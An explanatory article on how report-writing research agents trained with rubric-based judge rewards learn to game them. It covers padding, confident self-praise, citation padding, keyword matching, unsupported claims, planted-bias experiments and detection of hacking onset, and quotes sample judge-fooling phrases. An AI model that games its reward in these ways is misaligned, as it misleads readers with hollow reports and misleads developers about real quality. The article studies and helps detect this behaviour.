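# How report-writing research agents exploit the model judges that reward them

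## How a report-writing agent is trained on a judge's score

A deep-research agent is a language model that takes a question, searches the web, reads sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Several companies offer one. OpenAI announced its agent, which runs inside ChatGPT, in *Introducing deep research* (2025). It promised people working in fields such as finance, science and policy a report in 5 to 30 minutes, with citations to specific sentences or passages.

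Developers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning. The model writes reports, a grader scores them, and training then updates the model's parameters to make reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training requires scoring far more reports than people could read, so the grader is usually a second language model. Researchers call the grader the judge and the model being trained the policy. The policy may learn to raise the judge's score in ways that don't help the person who reads the report.

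### From a question to a report

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of how such an agent works in *DR Tulu*, since they released its code and data along with the model. At every step the agent picks one of four actions. Asked how well heat pumps heat houses in cold climates, for example, it might first *think*, writing a plan to look for field trials and then for running costs. It then calls a *tool*, such as a web search or an index of scientific papers, and the software adds the returned text to the model's context. After some rounds of this, the model chooses to *answer*, which produces the report and ends the run. Inside the report, the *cite* action wraps a claim in a tag pointing to the retrieved snippet meant to support it, but nothing in the loop itself guarantees that the snippet does so.

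### Why there is no answer key

Reinforcement learning has done especially well where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The heat-pump report has no reference answer to compare it with. Two good reports might share hardly a sentence, and a bad one might reach the right conclusion but cite a source that doesn't support it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between reports and short-answer questions, because writing a report requires finding the relevant sources, integrating evidence across them, supporting claims with citations and organising the whole.

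For a while, developers of open agents mostly avoided the difficulty by training on short questions with one correct answer. The alternative came from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used rubrics, already common in benchmarks, as a training signal. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. The policy was a small model that answered medical and science questions without searching, so it was not yet a research agent. A stronger model, given a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. An answer key is then a special case of a rubric, with the single criterion "matches the known answer".

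Gunjal and colleagues used explicit criteria partly to avoid an older kind of gaming. They noted that reward models trained on human preferences tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. Their best variant beat training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. But GPT-4o-mini also graded that test, so some of the gain could reflect that judge's biases. This is much less of a concern for the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key.

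Developers soon applied rubric rewards to report writing. OpenAI had said in February 2025 that it trained its agent by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks, but it didn't describe how it graded reports. DR Tulu first circulated in 2025 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its developers describe it as the first fully open model trained directly on long-form research. Zhu and colleagues followed with a second such model in June 2026.

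### One training step

DR Tulu, whose training settings are public, is one example. Each step starts with 32 questions, and the policy writes eight separate reports on each question, making up to ten tool calls per report. The full run of 4,000 steps produces about a million reports.

The judge then receives a question, one report and one criterion, with an instruction to assess only that criterion. It returns 0, 1 or 2, which the software halves to give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge's prompt does not include the pages the agent retrieved, so it cannot check claims against their sources. A separate citation reward covers this, if developers use one.

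The rubric score is the weighted sum of the judgments, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, j_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $j_k$ the judgment on it. A negative weight marks a negative criterion, one that lowers the score when the judge finds an unwanted feature. Suppose the heat-pump question has this rubric, and a report earns these judgments:

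| Criterion | Weight | Judgment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains, with figures, how efficiency falls as it gets colder outside | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Compares running costs with those of a gas boiler | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Discusses defrost cycles | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that heat pumps cannot heat a house below freezing | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 6.5, the positive weights to 10, and the score is 0.65. If the policy adds the sentence "Defrost cycles are another important factor" and the judge gives it 0.5, the score rises to 0.75, although the reader has learned nothing about defrost cycles. Finishing the half-done cost comparison would have raised the original score only slightly more, to 0.80, and would probably have taken further searching. The false claim about freezing would have lowered the original score to 0.25. That penalty exists only because someone thought of the mistake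 in advance, and mistakes that no criterion covers don't lower the score.

Other groups compute the reward differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained on medical and science answers, not research reports. Their judge could mark each criterion only yes or no, so a passing mention received either the criterion's full weight or nothing. Their formula also gave credit for each negative criterion an answer avoided, though all the weights in their data were positive. Zhu and colleagues had the judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric score made up half of the total reward, format and citations a fifth each, and use of the search tool a tenth.

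What happens to the scores next depends on the training algorithm, and for all three of these groups that is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares each report only with the other reports on the same question. From each reward $r_i$ it subtracts the group's average, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread:

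$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result is the report's advantage. The update makes the text of a report more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. DeepSeekMath's version also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which limits how much training can amplify any single habit.

In the heat pump example, suppose seven of the eight reports score 0.65 and the one with the extra sentence scores 0.75. The average is 0.6625 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the eighth report gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. In the basic form of the method, a report's advantage applies equally to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in it. The sentence on defrost cycles is therefore reinforced as much as the careful paragraph on efficiency, and so are the report's length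 and tone. The update doesn't identify which sentence raised the score. Only repetition over many groups can separate the features that tend to go with a higher score from the rest, and training reinforces those features whether or not they are useful.

The division also lets small differences in score count as much as large ones. If the passing mention had been worth 0.01 instead of 0.10, the advantage would still have been +2.6, because the spread would have shrunk along with the gap. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and traces reward hacking in image generators to it. When all the images in a group score nearly the same, tiny and partly random differences steer the update. The same arithmetic applies to reports, but a paper on images can't show whether the damage there is as large. Some developers drop the division and keep only the difference from the average, a variant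 known as Dr.GRPO.

### Five ways to score without improving

Researchers who look for gaming in long answers keep coming back to five behaviours.

*Length inflation* is added length that gives the reader no new information. The heat-pump report states its finding on efficiency in the introduction, in a separate section and again under "key takeaways". It also includes a page on how refrigerants work, which the user didn't request.

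A *confident tone* conveys more certainty, or more quality, than the evidence warrants. The report may declare that its "comprehensive and rigorous analysis definitively establishes" something that rests on a single field trial. Such self-praise also counts as confident tone, since it is aimed at the judge and gives the reader no information about heat pumps. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that its agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately, but this describes the finished product and doesn't show whether the reward contributed to the problem.

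*Citation padding* means adding citations that raise the score but do not support the claims they are attached to. The paragraph on running costs has four links, including one to a manufacturer's home page, but none gives a running cost. Shao and colleagues mention a related behaviour, verbatim copying, as a way for a policy to maximise citation precision, which measures whether the cited text bears on the claim. A copied sentence matches its source, so the citation is sound, but the reader does not get a synthesis of the sources.

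The added sentence on defrost cycles is a case of *keyword matching*, in which a report uses the terms of a criterion without the substance. It works best on presence-based criteria, which a report meets by mentioning something, whatever else it says. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that state what a report should say from criteria that only name a topic, and warn that a model can do well on the second sort by "superficially mentioning a point". Mahmoud and colleagues describe two related errors by judges. In one, a criterion requires two things and the judge credits an answer that contains one of them. In the other, a criterion requires a precise claim and the judge credits an answer that is only on the right topic. The policy normally doesn't have the rubric while it writes, so it can't copy the wording, but training can teach it to touch on whatever a rubric for that sort of question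 is likely to list.

*Unsupported claims* are statements that the retrieved sources don't support, whether or not they are true. For example, an invented percentage for the loss of efficiency at −15 °C appears to meet the first criterion in the table. A judge that has only the question, the report and the criterion can check the number only against its own memory, and may not check it at all. The behaviours overlap, so an invented percentage with an irrelevant link attached is also citation padding.

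### When this counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Showing it requires evidence that links a behaviour to the score, for instance that the behaviour grows during training and that the judge gives higher scores to reports that show it. An invented figure in a finished report is not enough, because weak models invent figures even when they aren't rewarded for it.

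Theorists have tried to make the idea exact. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, here the judge's score, with the true reward it stands in for. In the notation of *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), $J(\pi)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies with

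$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi'),$$

so that moving from the first policy to the second improves the score and harms the thing itself. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if one allows every possible policy that chooses with some randomness, a pair escapes this only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any rubric is hackable in that sense. The theorem does not tell us whether a few thousand steps of GRPO will actually arrive at a policy that exploits the fact.

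*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a run as reward hacking only when the optimised policy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose the reports improve for the first half of training and then lose part of the gain, while the judge's score climbs throughout. In the second half, the score and the quality move in opposite directions, which is the pattern Skalse and colleagues describe. *Correlated Proxies* would not count this run as reward hacking, because the final reports are still better than the original ones. The working definition above is broader than either, since it also counts a rising score with flat quality, which would also mislead a developer who sees only the score.

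None of these definitions mentions length, and a longer report is not in itself evidence of hacking. Rubrics reward coverage, which takes words. A properly sourced section on defrost cycles would raise the example's score from 0.65 to 0.85 and make the report both longer and better. The training algorithm can also add length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. A long bad answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the policy drifts towards longer bad answers even if the judge doesn't give longer answers higher scores. Shao and colleagues instead average over tokens across reports, which removes that division, so this effect can explain longer reports in some training runs but not others. To show that the growth is hacking, one would have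 to show that the extra words raised the training judge's score and that a human reader, or a judge not used in training, found the report no better for them.

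## Why a judge's score can rise while the report does not improve

To claim that extra words raised the score and not the quality, one has to split the score into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

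where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ noise. On their account, reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. In the heat-pump example, the 0.10 that the report gained from its empty sentence on defrost cycles belongs entirely to $B$.

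Random errors in a judge's scores do less harm than bias. Training reinforces a report that scored well by luck, but the next report of the same kind won't benefit from the same error, so over many groups these errors roughly cancel. Biased errors don't cancel, because they favour the same feature every time. A judge that errs often but at random may therefore be safer to train on than one that errs rarely but always in the same direction.

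The equation mainly defines $B$ as whatever remains of the score after accounting for the report's true worth, $r_{\text{true}}$, which nobody can observe for a real report. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two sources of $B$. The judge may credit a criterion that the report does not meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric includes the wrong criteria or omits important ones. A better judge helps only with the first problem.

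Quality and bias can also rise together. Suppose training lifts the average score from 0.65 to 0.85, with 0.12 of the gain coming from quality and 0.08 from bias. This doesn't meet the condition for hacking, but a developer who trusts the score will overestimate the improvement by two thirds.

Researchers saw this problem well before anyone trained on rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which learn from preference data to give a response a single score. They used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters so they could measure the true reward as often as they liked. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then declined. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the rise was roughly proportional to the square root of the distance.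 Penalizing that distance, as many developers do with GRPO, let the policy reach a higher proxy score (the score it was trained to raise) at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Skalse and colleagues give a toy example of a hackable reward that applies well to rubrics. An owner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values all three equally. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although it does half as much useful work. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal cannot happen. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in. A rubric for a long report will seldom pass this test, because it would have to list so much that accuracy on unlisted points, readability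 and proportion together mattered less than any single listed item, such as a paragraph on defrost cycles.

### Why extra text rarely costs points

Take a report $y$ and add a passage $z$ to it. With the scoring formula of the heat-pump example, the score changes by

$$S(y+z) - S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,\big[\,j_k(y+z) - j_k(y)\,\big]}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

If criterion $k$ is presence-based, any earlier mention is still there after the addition, so $j_k$ can only rise or stay the same. If all the criteria are presence-based and all the weights are positive, no term in the sum can be negative, so the extra passage may raise the score but cannot lower it.

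The policy writes without access to the rubric, so any further passage might meet a criterion the report has missed, and adding one has no expected loss. If a paragraph has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a missing criterion that carries 2 of the 10 available points, it raises the expected score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain shrinks once the report has met most of the criteria, but even then cutting text would not raise the expected score. Contradictory passages can help the score for the same reason. A report that says in one section that heat pumps are cheaper to run than gas boilers, and in another that they are more expensive, can meet a presence-based criterion for either answer.

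The score can rise this way even if the judge makes no mistakes, but only if extra text carries no penalty. Developers can add one through negative criteria, a criterion for concision or a direct deduction for length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), where the models answered questions about sound recordings, responses grew without bound when the researchers removed the length penalty.

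*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also argues that a weighted sum favours easy criteria, because it gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In a medical answer, deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink enough fluids. A small model makes that decision unreliably but can produce the reminder almost every time, so it can raise its score more easily with the reminder. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favours, not as proof of what training will produce.

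One can check part of it without training anything. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and recorded how the rubric reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
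| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so only the first edit had an effect distinguishable from noise. An answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining a medical term.

How well keyword matching works depends on how the criteria are written. The researchers compared the effect of a bare mention with that of adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required. The mention raised the reward 32% as much as the added material did in medicine and 13% as much in general dialogue. It had no detectable effect in science, where the criteria required steps such as deriving a threshold energy from a stated principle, and 195 of 300 mentions left the reward unchanged. But the added material raised the reward in all four domains tested, by 10.8 points in science and 22.7 in medicine,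 presumably because it met some criteria anyway. Stricter wording can thus stop a policy from raising its reward with keywords, while writing more still raises it. All of these answers were written without searching, and a report rubric may well contain both strict and loosely worded criteria.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates length from coverage in short answers graded against a rubric. Within a single question, all six judges gave longer answers higher scores, with median rank correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. The advantage disappeared across writers, where answer sheets averaging about 230 characters per answer scored 0.875 and those averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The longer answer to a given question did better because it covered more criteria, not because judges simply like long texts. This fits the argument above that a passage that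 meets no new criterion adds nothing to the score.

Cutting length alone may not fix the problem either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that halving the response limit during training made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their scores on physician-written criteria kept out of training.

### A perfect score in one sentence

The same kind of scoring can also produce text that is far too short. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic abstracts of biomedical papers. Each prompt specified eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism and whether the paper mentions a disease. A second model read the abstract and chose a value for each attribute from a fixed list. The reward was the share of attributes that matched the prompt.

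During training, the policy began to write one-sentence abstracts. One stated only that the researchers had evaluated whether synaptic plasticity in larvae persists when the formation of spatial memory is altered in *Drosophila*, the fruit fly. It scored 8 out of 8. The word "Drosophila" was enough to match both the organism and the sample size, because work on flies implies animal replicates. The "no specific disease" field matched because the sentence mentioned no disease. Real abstracts in the dataset are about 300 tokens long, and the generated text matched them far less closely as the reward rose. Hu and colleagues point out that the scoring model checked each field independently, so the reward did not depend on whether the text was an abstract at all.

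This policy wrote less, although the argument about presence-based criteria predicts that it would write more. Two differences in the set-up probably explain this. The policy had the eight attributes in its prompt, so it didn't have to guess what the scorer would look for. And once a sentence had met every field, extra text could lower the score, since a second organism or a passing reference to a disease might change the value that the scorer read off. A deep-research agent normally has to guess, so it is more likely to exploit the judge by writing more, but this isn't certain. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on rubric rewards for health conversations gave final answers averaging 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. Its developers warn that short answers don't rule out other shortcuts.

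### Which weakness the policy exploits first

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a policy can learn to use one only if it sometimes produces the text in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a quantity that one can measure before training. They call it exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the rate at which the starting policy produces a pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, or how often it credits the pattern when it shouldn't. Their product is the number of undeserved rewards the judge gives the pattern per step at the start of training.

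Suppose a step has 256 responses, as in both this study and DR Tulu's training. The policy produces one pattern in 2% of responses, and the judge wrongly accepts it 60% of the time, so about 3.1 samples per step are rewarded (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). The judge accepts a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produces it in only 0.5% of responses, which gives about 1.2. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, even though training reinforces the first more than twice as often.

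Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the judge accepted or rejected each of its answers by comparing it with the known one. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were correct. The 14 patterns were texts that earlier work had shown to fool judges, including a single "{", the words "Thought process:" and the sentence "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct."

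The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too few for training to pick up. The researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting policies, so that a pattern the judge often accepted was common in one set of runs and rare in another. They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, with seven judges. Three of the runs were controls without planted patterns.

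Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and how often the policy produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the one produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs it led on neither measure. A pattern with twice the exposure also took hold in about half as many steps. Six further runs had just two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure scored lower on one of the two measures. In all six, the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first. Two of those runs nearly reproduce the example above. The policy boasted about its advanced algorithms in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted this 61% of the time, while it accepted a rarer pattern 90% of the time. The boast took hold first in both runs, at steps 60 and 50.

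A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and was more accurate on ordinary answers, but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one of three. The false-positive rate, however, was nearly as good as exposure at the coarser task of separating patterns that the policy exploited at some point from those it never did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the false-positive rate scored 0.937.

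Exposure also does not predict which pattern will be most common at the end of a run. In one of the two runs with the boast, the rarer pattern overtook it by step 300. Once most responses in a group contain the boast, the group's average approaches 61%. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time can still beat that average if the policy occasionally produces it.

### Why hard questions make it worse

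All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 were not exploited. The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses in both sets, so they were no more likely to accept one on a hard problem.

The difference lies in how GRPO computes the advantage. In a group of eight with yes-or-no rewards, of which a share $q$ receive the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

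$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

If only one of the eight answers in the group earns a reward, $q$ is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. (The heat-pump example gave 2.6 for the same pattern of scores because it used a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) If six of the eight earn a reward, the advantage is about 0.5. A trick that succeeds where every honest attempt fails gets about five times the reinforcement of one that succeeds among many correct answers. In the actual runs the gap was smaller, about 2.6 to 1, because the judges accepted roughly a fifth of the answers on hard problems and two thirds on easy ones. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr.GRPO does, would have reduced the gap to about 2 to 1. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

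### From yes-or-no verdicts to graded reports

In the mathematics runs, a lone "{" replaces the whole answer, whereas a report can contain padded paragraphs alongside real work. This may be the most important difference between these runs and the training of a report writer. One pattern also tended to crowd out the rest in the mathematics runs, but the same report can be long, self-assured and full of irrelevant links. In addition, the policy was small, and the patterns were known in advance and had been put there by fine-tuning.

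The arithmetic of GRPO also applies to graded scores. The counterpart of the false-positive rate is the average amount that a habit adds to the score, and the pressure towards the habit depends on how often it occurs and how far it lifts a report above its group. These habits would hardly need to be planted, since language models already list side topics and write confident summaries. A habit can even be too common for training to strengthen. If all eight reports on a question end with a "key takeaways" section, none of them gains an advantage from it. The pressure is probably strongest on features that vary between reports, such as the number of topics mentioned.

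Padding also has more influence on training when the eight reports hardly differ in real quality. Suppose one of the eight contains a passing mention that adds 0.10 to its score. If the quality of the reports otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, the mention contributes about 2.3 to that report's advantage. If the standard deviation is 0.20, it contributes about 0.4. When no good field trials of heat pumps exist and all eight searches find nothing, padding may decide which report training reinforces.

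Wang and colleagues planted biases in judges that used rubrics to give graded scores for health answers and instruction following. The policy exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to accompany good answers. Length and breadth of coverage tend to accompany good reports, so a report-writing agent might exploit a judge's preference for them early. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues trained a model that searches and writes reports, and their results do not show whether measuring exposure beforehand would identify the first bad habit of a deep-research agent.

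## Experiments with biases planted in the judge

Researchers began planting biases in judges after developers had run into similar ones by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter chat model on more than 5,000 prompts, with rubrics drawn from a bank of over 10,000. The tasks ranged from following precise instructions to creative and empathetic writing, but did not include searching or writing research reports. Early in training, the model's reward rose quickly, but its answers did not really improve.

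Huang and colleagues went through the answers with unusually high rewards and built a filter from the patterns they found. In later training, an answer scored zero if its opening sentence praised the user's question, as in "This is a great question," or if it included praise of the answer itself, such as a note calling it "a well-structured and comprehensive response". They describe the filter's effect only in general terms, saying that sudden jumps in reward no longer ruined the runs and that they could train for longer. Both habits turned up in ordinary rubric training, but Huang and colleagues don't report how common they were or how much they added to the score.

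Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to measure such things. It turns their split of a score into quality and bias into a working reward with a bias of known size. One judge scores each answer against its rubric. A second judge looks for a single planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

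An answer that scores 0.40 on the rubric gets a bonus of 0.50 if it contains the feature, and its total of 0.90 beats an honest answer that scores 0.80. The software records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers could see at every step how much of the reward came from the bonus.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which they trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or health questions. Both judges were copies of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each run had one of four planted features:

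- *Specific words*: words related to "empower" in the instruction tasks, and closing phrases such as "feel free" in the health answers.
- *Tone*: blessing phrases, which in practice meant polite or reassuring closings.
- *Self-praise*: remarks on the answer's own quality or on how well it meets the request.
- *Format*: a division of the whole answer into three parts.

The design depends on the clean judge measuring quality fairly. Two of the researchers checked this by marking answers from 24 training steps themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, their marks differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. But they used the same rubrics as the judge, so the check could not reveal faults in the rubrics.

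### When the policy found the bonus

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking from two signals. The first is the average gap between the biased and the clean reward. Since the bonus is always 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers contain the feature. The second is the share of top-scoring answers (0.99 or more) in which a pattern search finds the feature. They smoothed both signals over five steps and found the earliest step where both passed their thresholds. Any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs, took the most frequent result as the onset and reported the full range.

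The last column of the table gives the odds ratio, which measures whether the feature tended to accompany good answers before hacking began.

| Training data | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
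| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | none | – | – |
| Health | Format | none | – | – |

The definition tests only whether the feature has spread, not whether the clean score stalls or falls, although it typically does in the training curves of the hacked runs. The second signal also partly follows from the first, because with the bonus an answer needs only about half marks on the rubric to count as top-scoring.

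The policy never exploited the bonus in the last two settings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare for the policy to learn, since few answers to an instruction task end with a blessing. This would fit the exposure account of Lyu and colleagues. The policy might have learned to exploit the bonus in a longer run.

### Why some features spread sooner and faster

To explain the differences in onset, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any run was hacked. They counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5 and compared how often good and bad answers contained the feature:

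$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}}{1 - p_{\text{good}}} \div \frac{p_{\text{bad}}}{1 - p_{\text{bad}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good answers that contain the feature, and $p_{\text{bad}}$ is the share of bad answers that do. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio about 0.58. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and bad answers.

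Within each dataset, the policy found the features in order of their odds ratios, from highest to lowest. GRPO plausibly explains this order. If answers containing self-praise score 0.2 lower on the rubric on average, a 0.5 bonus gives them a net advantage of only 0.3, because training towards better answers also discourages self-praise. A feature that is equally common in good and bad answers keeps the full bonus.

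Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy finds a bias sooner when the feature is entangled with good answers. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because even the highest ratios are barely above 1. Self-praise stands out because it went with bad answers and took more than 450 steps to spread. With three features per dataset, chance alone would also produce the predicted order in both datasets one time in 36.

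Further runs with other bonus sizes weaken the claim. The researchers say that the relation held at bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, but they retested only two settings, and at 0.3 and 1.0 the one with the higher odds ratio was found later. With a bonus of 0.3, format had a ratio of 0.88 and was found at step 316, while specific words in health answers had a ratio of 0.79 and were found at step 133. The two settings use different data, which may explain the reversal. Bonus size had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for specific words from step 133 to step 70. How often the untrained model produced each feature may also matter, but the odds ratio doesn't account for it.

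The researchers also found that, after the onset, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every hacked run except the one for format. To find out why, they asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with specific words, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the three-part format. They infer that features spread more slowly when they are harder for the policy to produce. A larger bonus did not make format spread faster; it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at all three bonus sizes. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single hard-to-produce feature, which the policy exploited on only one dataset.

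The planted words spread early on both datasets, but this is weak evidence of how rubric keywords spread. The bonus for "empower" was the same for every question, so the policy needed to learn only one word. The keyword matching that Mahmoud and colleagues observed in natural judges depends on each question's criteria, which the policy has to predict.

### What the bonus cost

After training, Wang and colleagues tested the models without the bonus. They measured in-domain performance with IFBench, which uses checkable instructions, for the models trained on instructions, and with HealthBench for those trained on health questions. The general tests were Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of answers, and WritingBench, which tests writing.

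| Trained on | Bonus for | In-domain test | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Health | Nothing | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health | Specific words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
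| Health | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Every model that exploited a bonus did worse on its own kind of task than the model trained without one. Self-praise lowered scores the most, by 9.6 points on instructions and 11.3 on health. The untrained model had scored 31.7 and 42.8, so both self-praising models ended up worse than before training. The other two health models stayed slightly above 42.8. They missed most of the improvement training could have brought, but because they did no worse than the untrained model, they would not count as hacked under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

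Arena-Hard scores mostly did not reflect the damage. The self-praising model trained on instructions scored highest in its group, although it was the worst at following instructions. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard alone would therefore have preferred it to the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planted habits happen to match the preferences of the model that compares the answers. Differences of one or two points may also be noise.

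The model that Huang and colleagues released shows a similar split. An outside retest in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that it beat its base model on several open-ended tests, most clearly on Arena-Hard, but did worse on two instruction-following tests, IFBench and IFEval. The lower scores need not be a sign of hacking. Huang and colleagues report that training on creativity and empathy rubrics alone lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, and they attribute such losses to a conflict between creative and strictly constrained tasks.

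### Finding the onset in a training log

Outside an experiment, a developer has no clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether an agent could find when hacking began from what a developer normally has: the step number, the prompt, the answer, the total score and the rubric. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for sampling answers, searching them for patterns and running its own calculations. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs at different steps, then narrows down when it starts to become more frequent.

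In the six hacked runs, the best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Four of its six estimates were within the reported range, and the other two missed it by 5 and 6 steps. Most of the total error came from the format run, where the agent chose step 383 instead of 301, though that run's range was wide enough to include 383. A general-purpose coding agent using the same language model was off by 33 steps on average, so the specialised search procedure probably helped.

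Simpler monitors, which read three answers with the policy's reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step in isolation, did much worse. They missed three of the six runs, all on health questions, and seeing the scores did not reduce the misses. A single friendly closing line looks harmless, and becomes suspicious only when nearly every later answer has one and the early answers did not.

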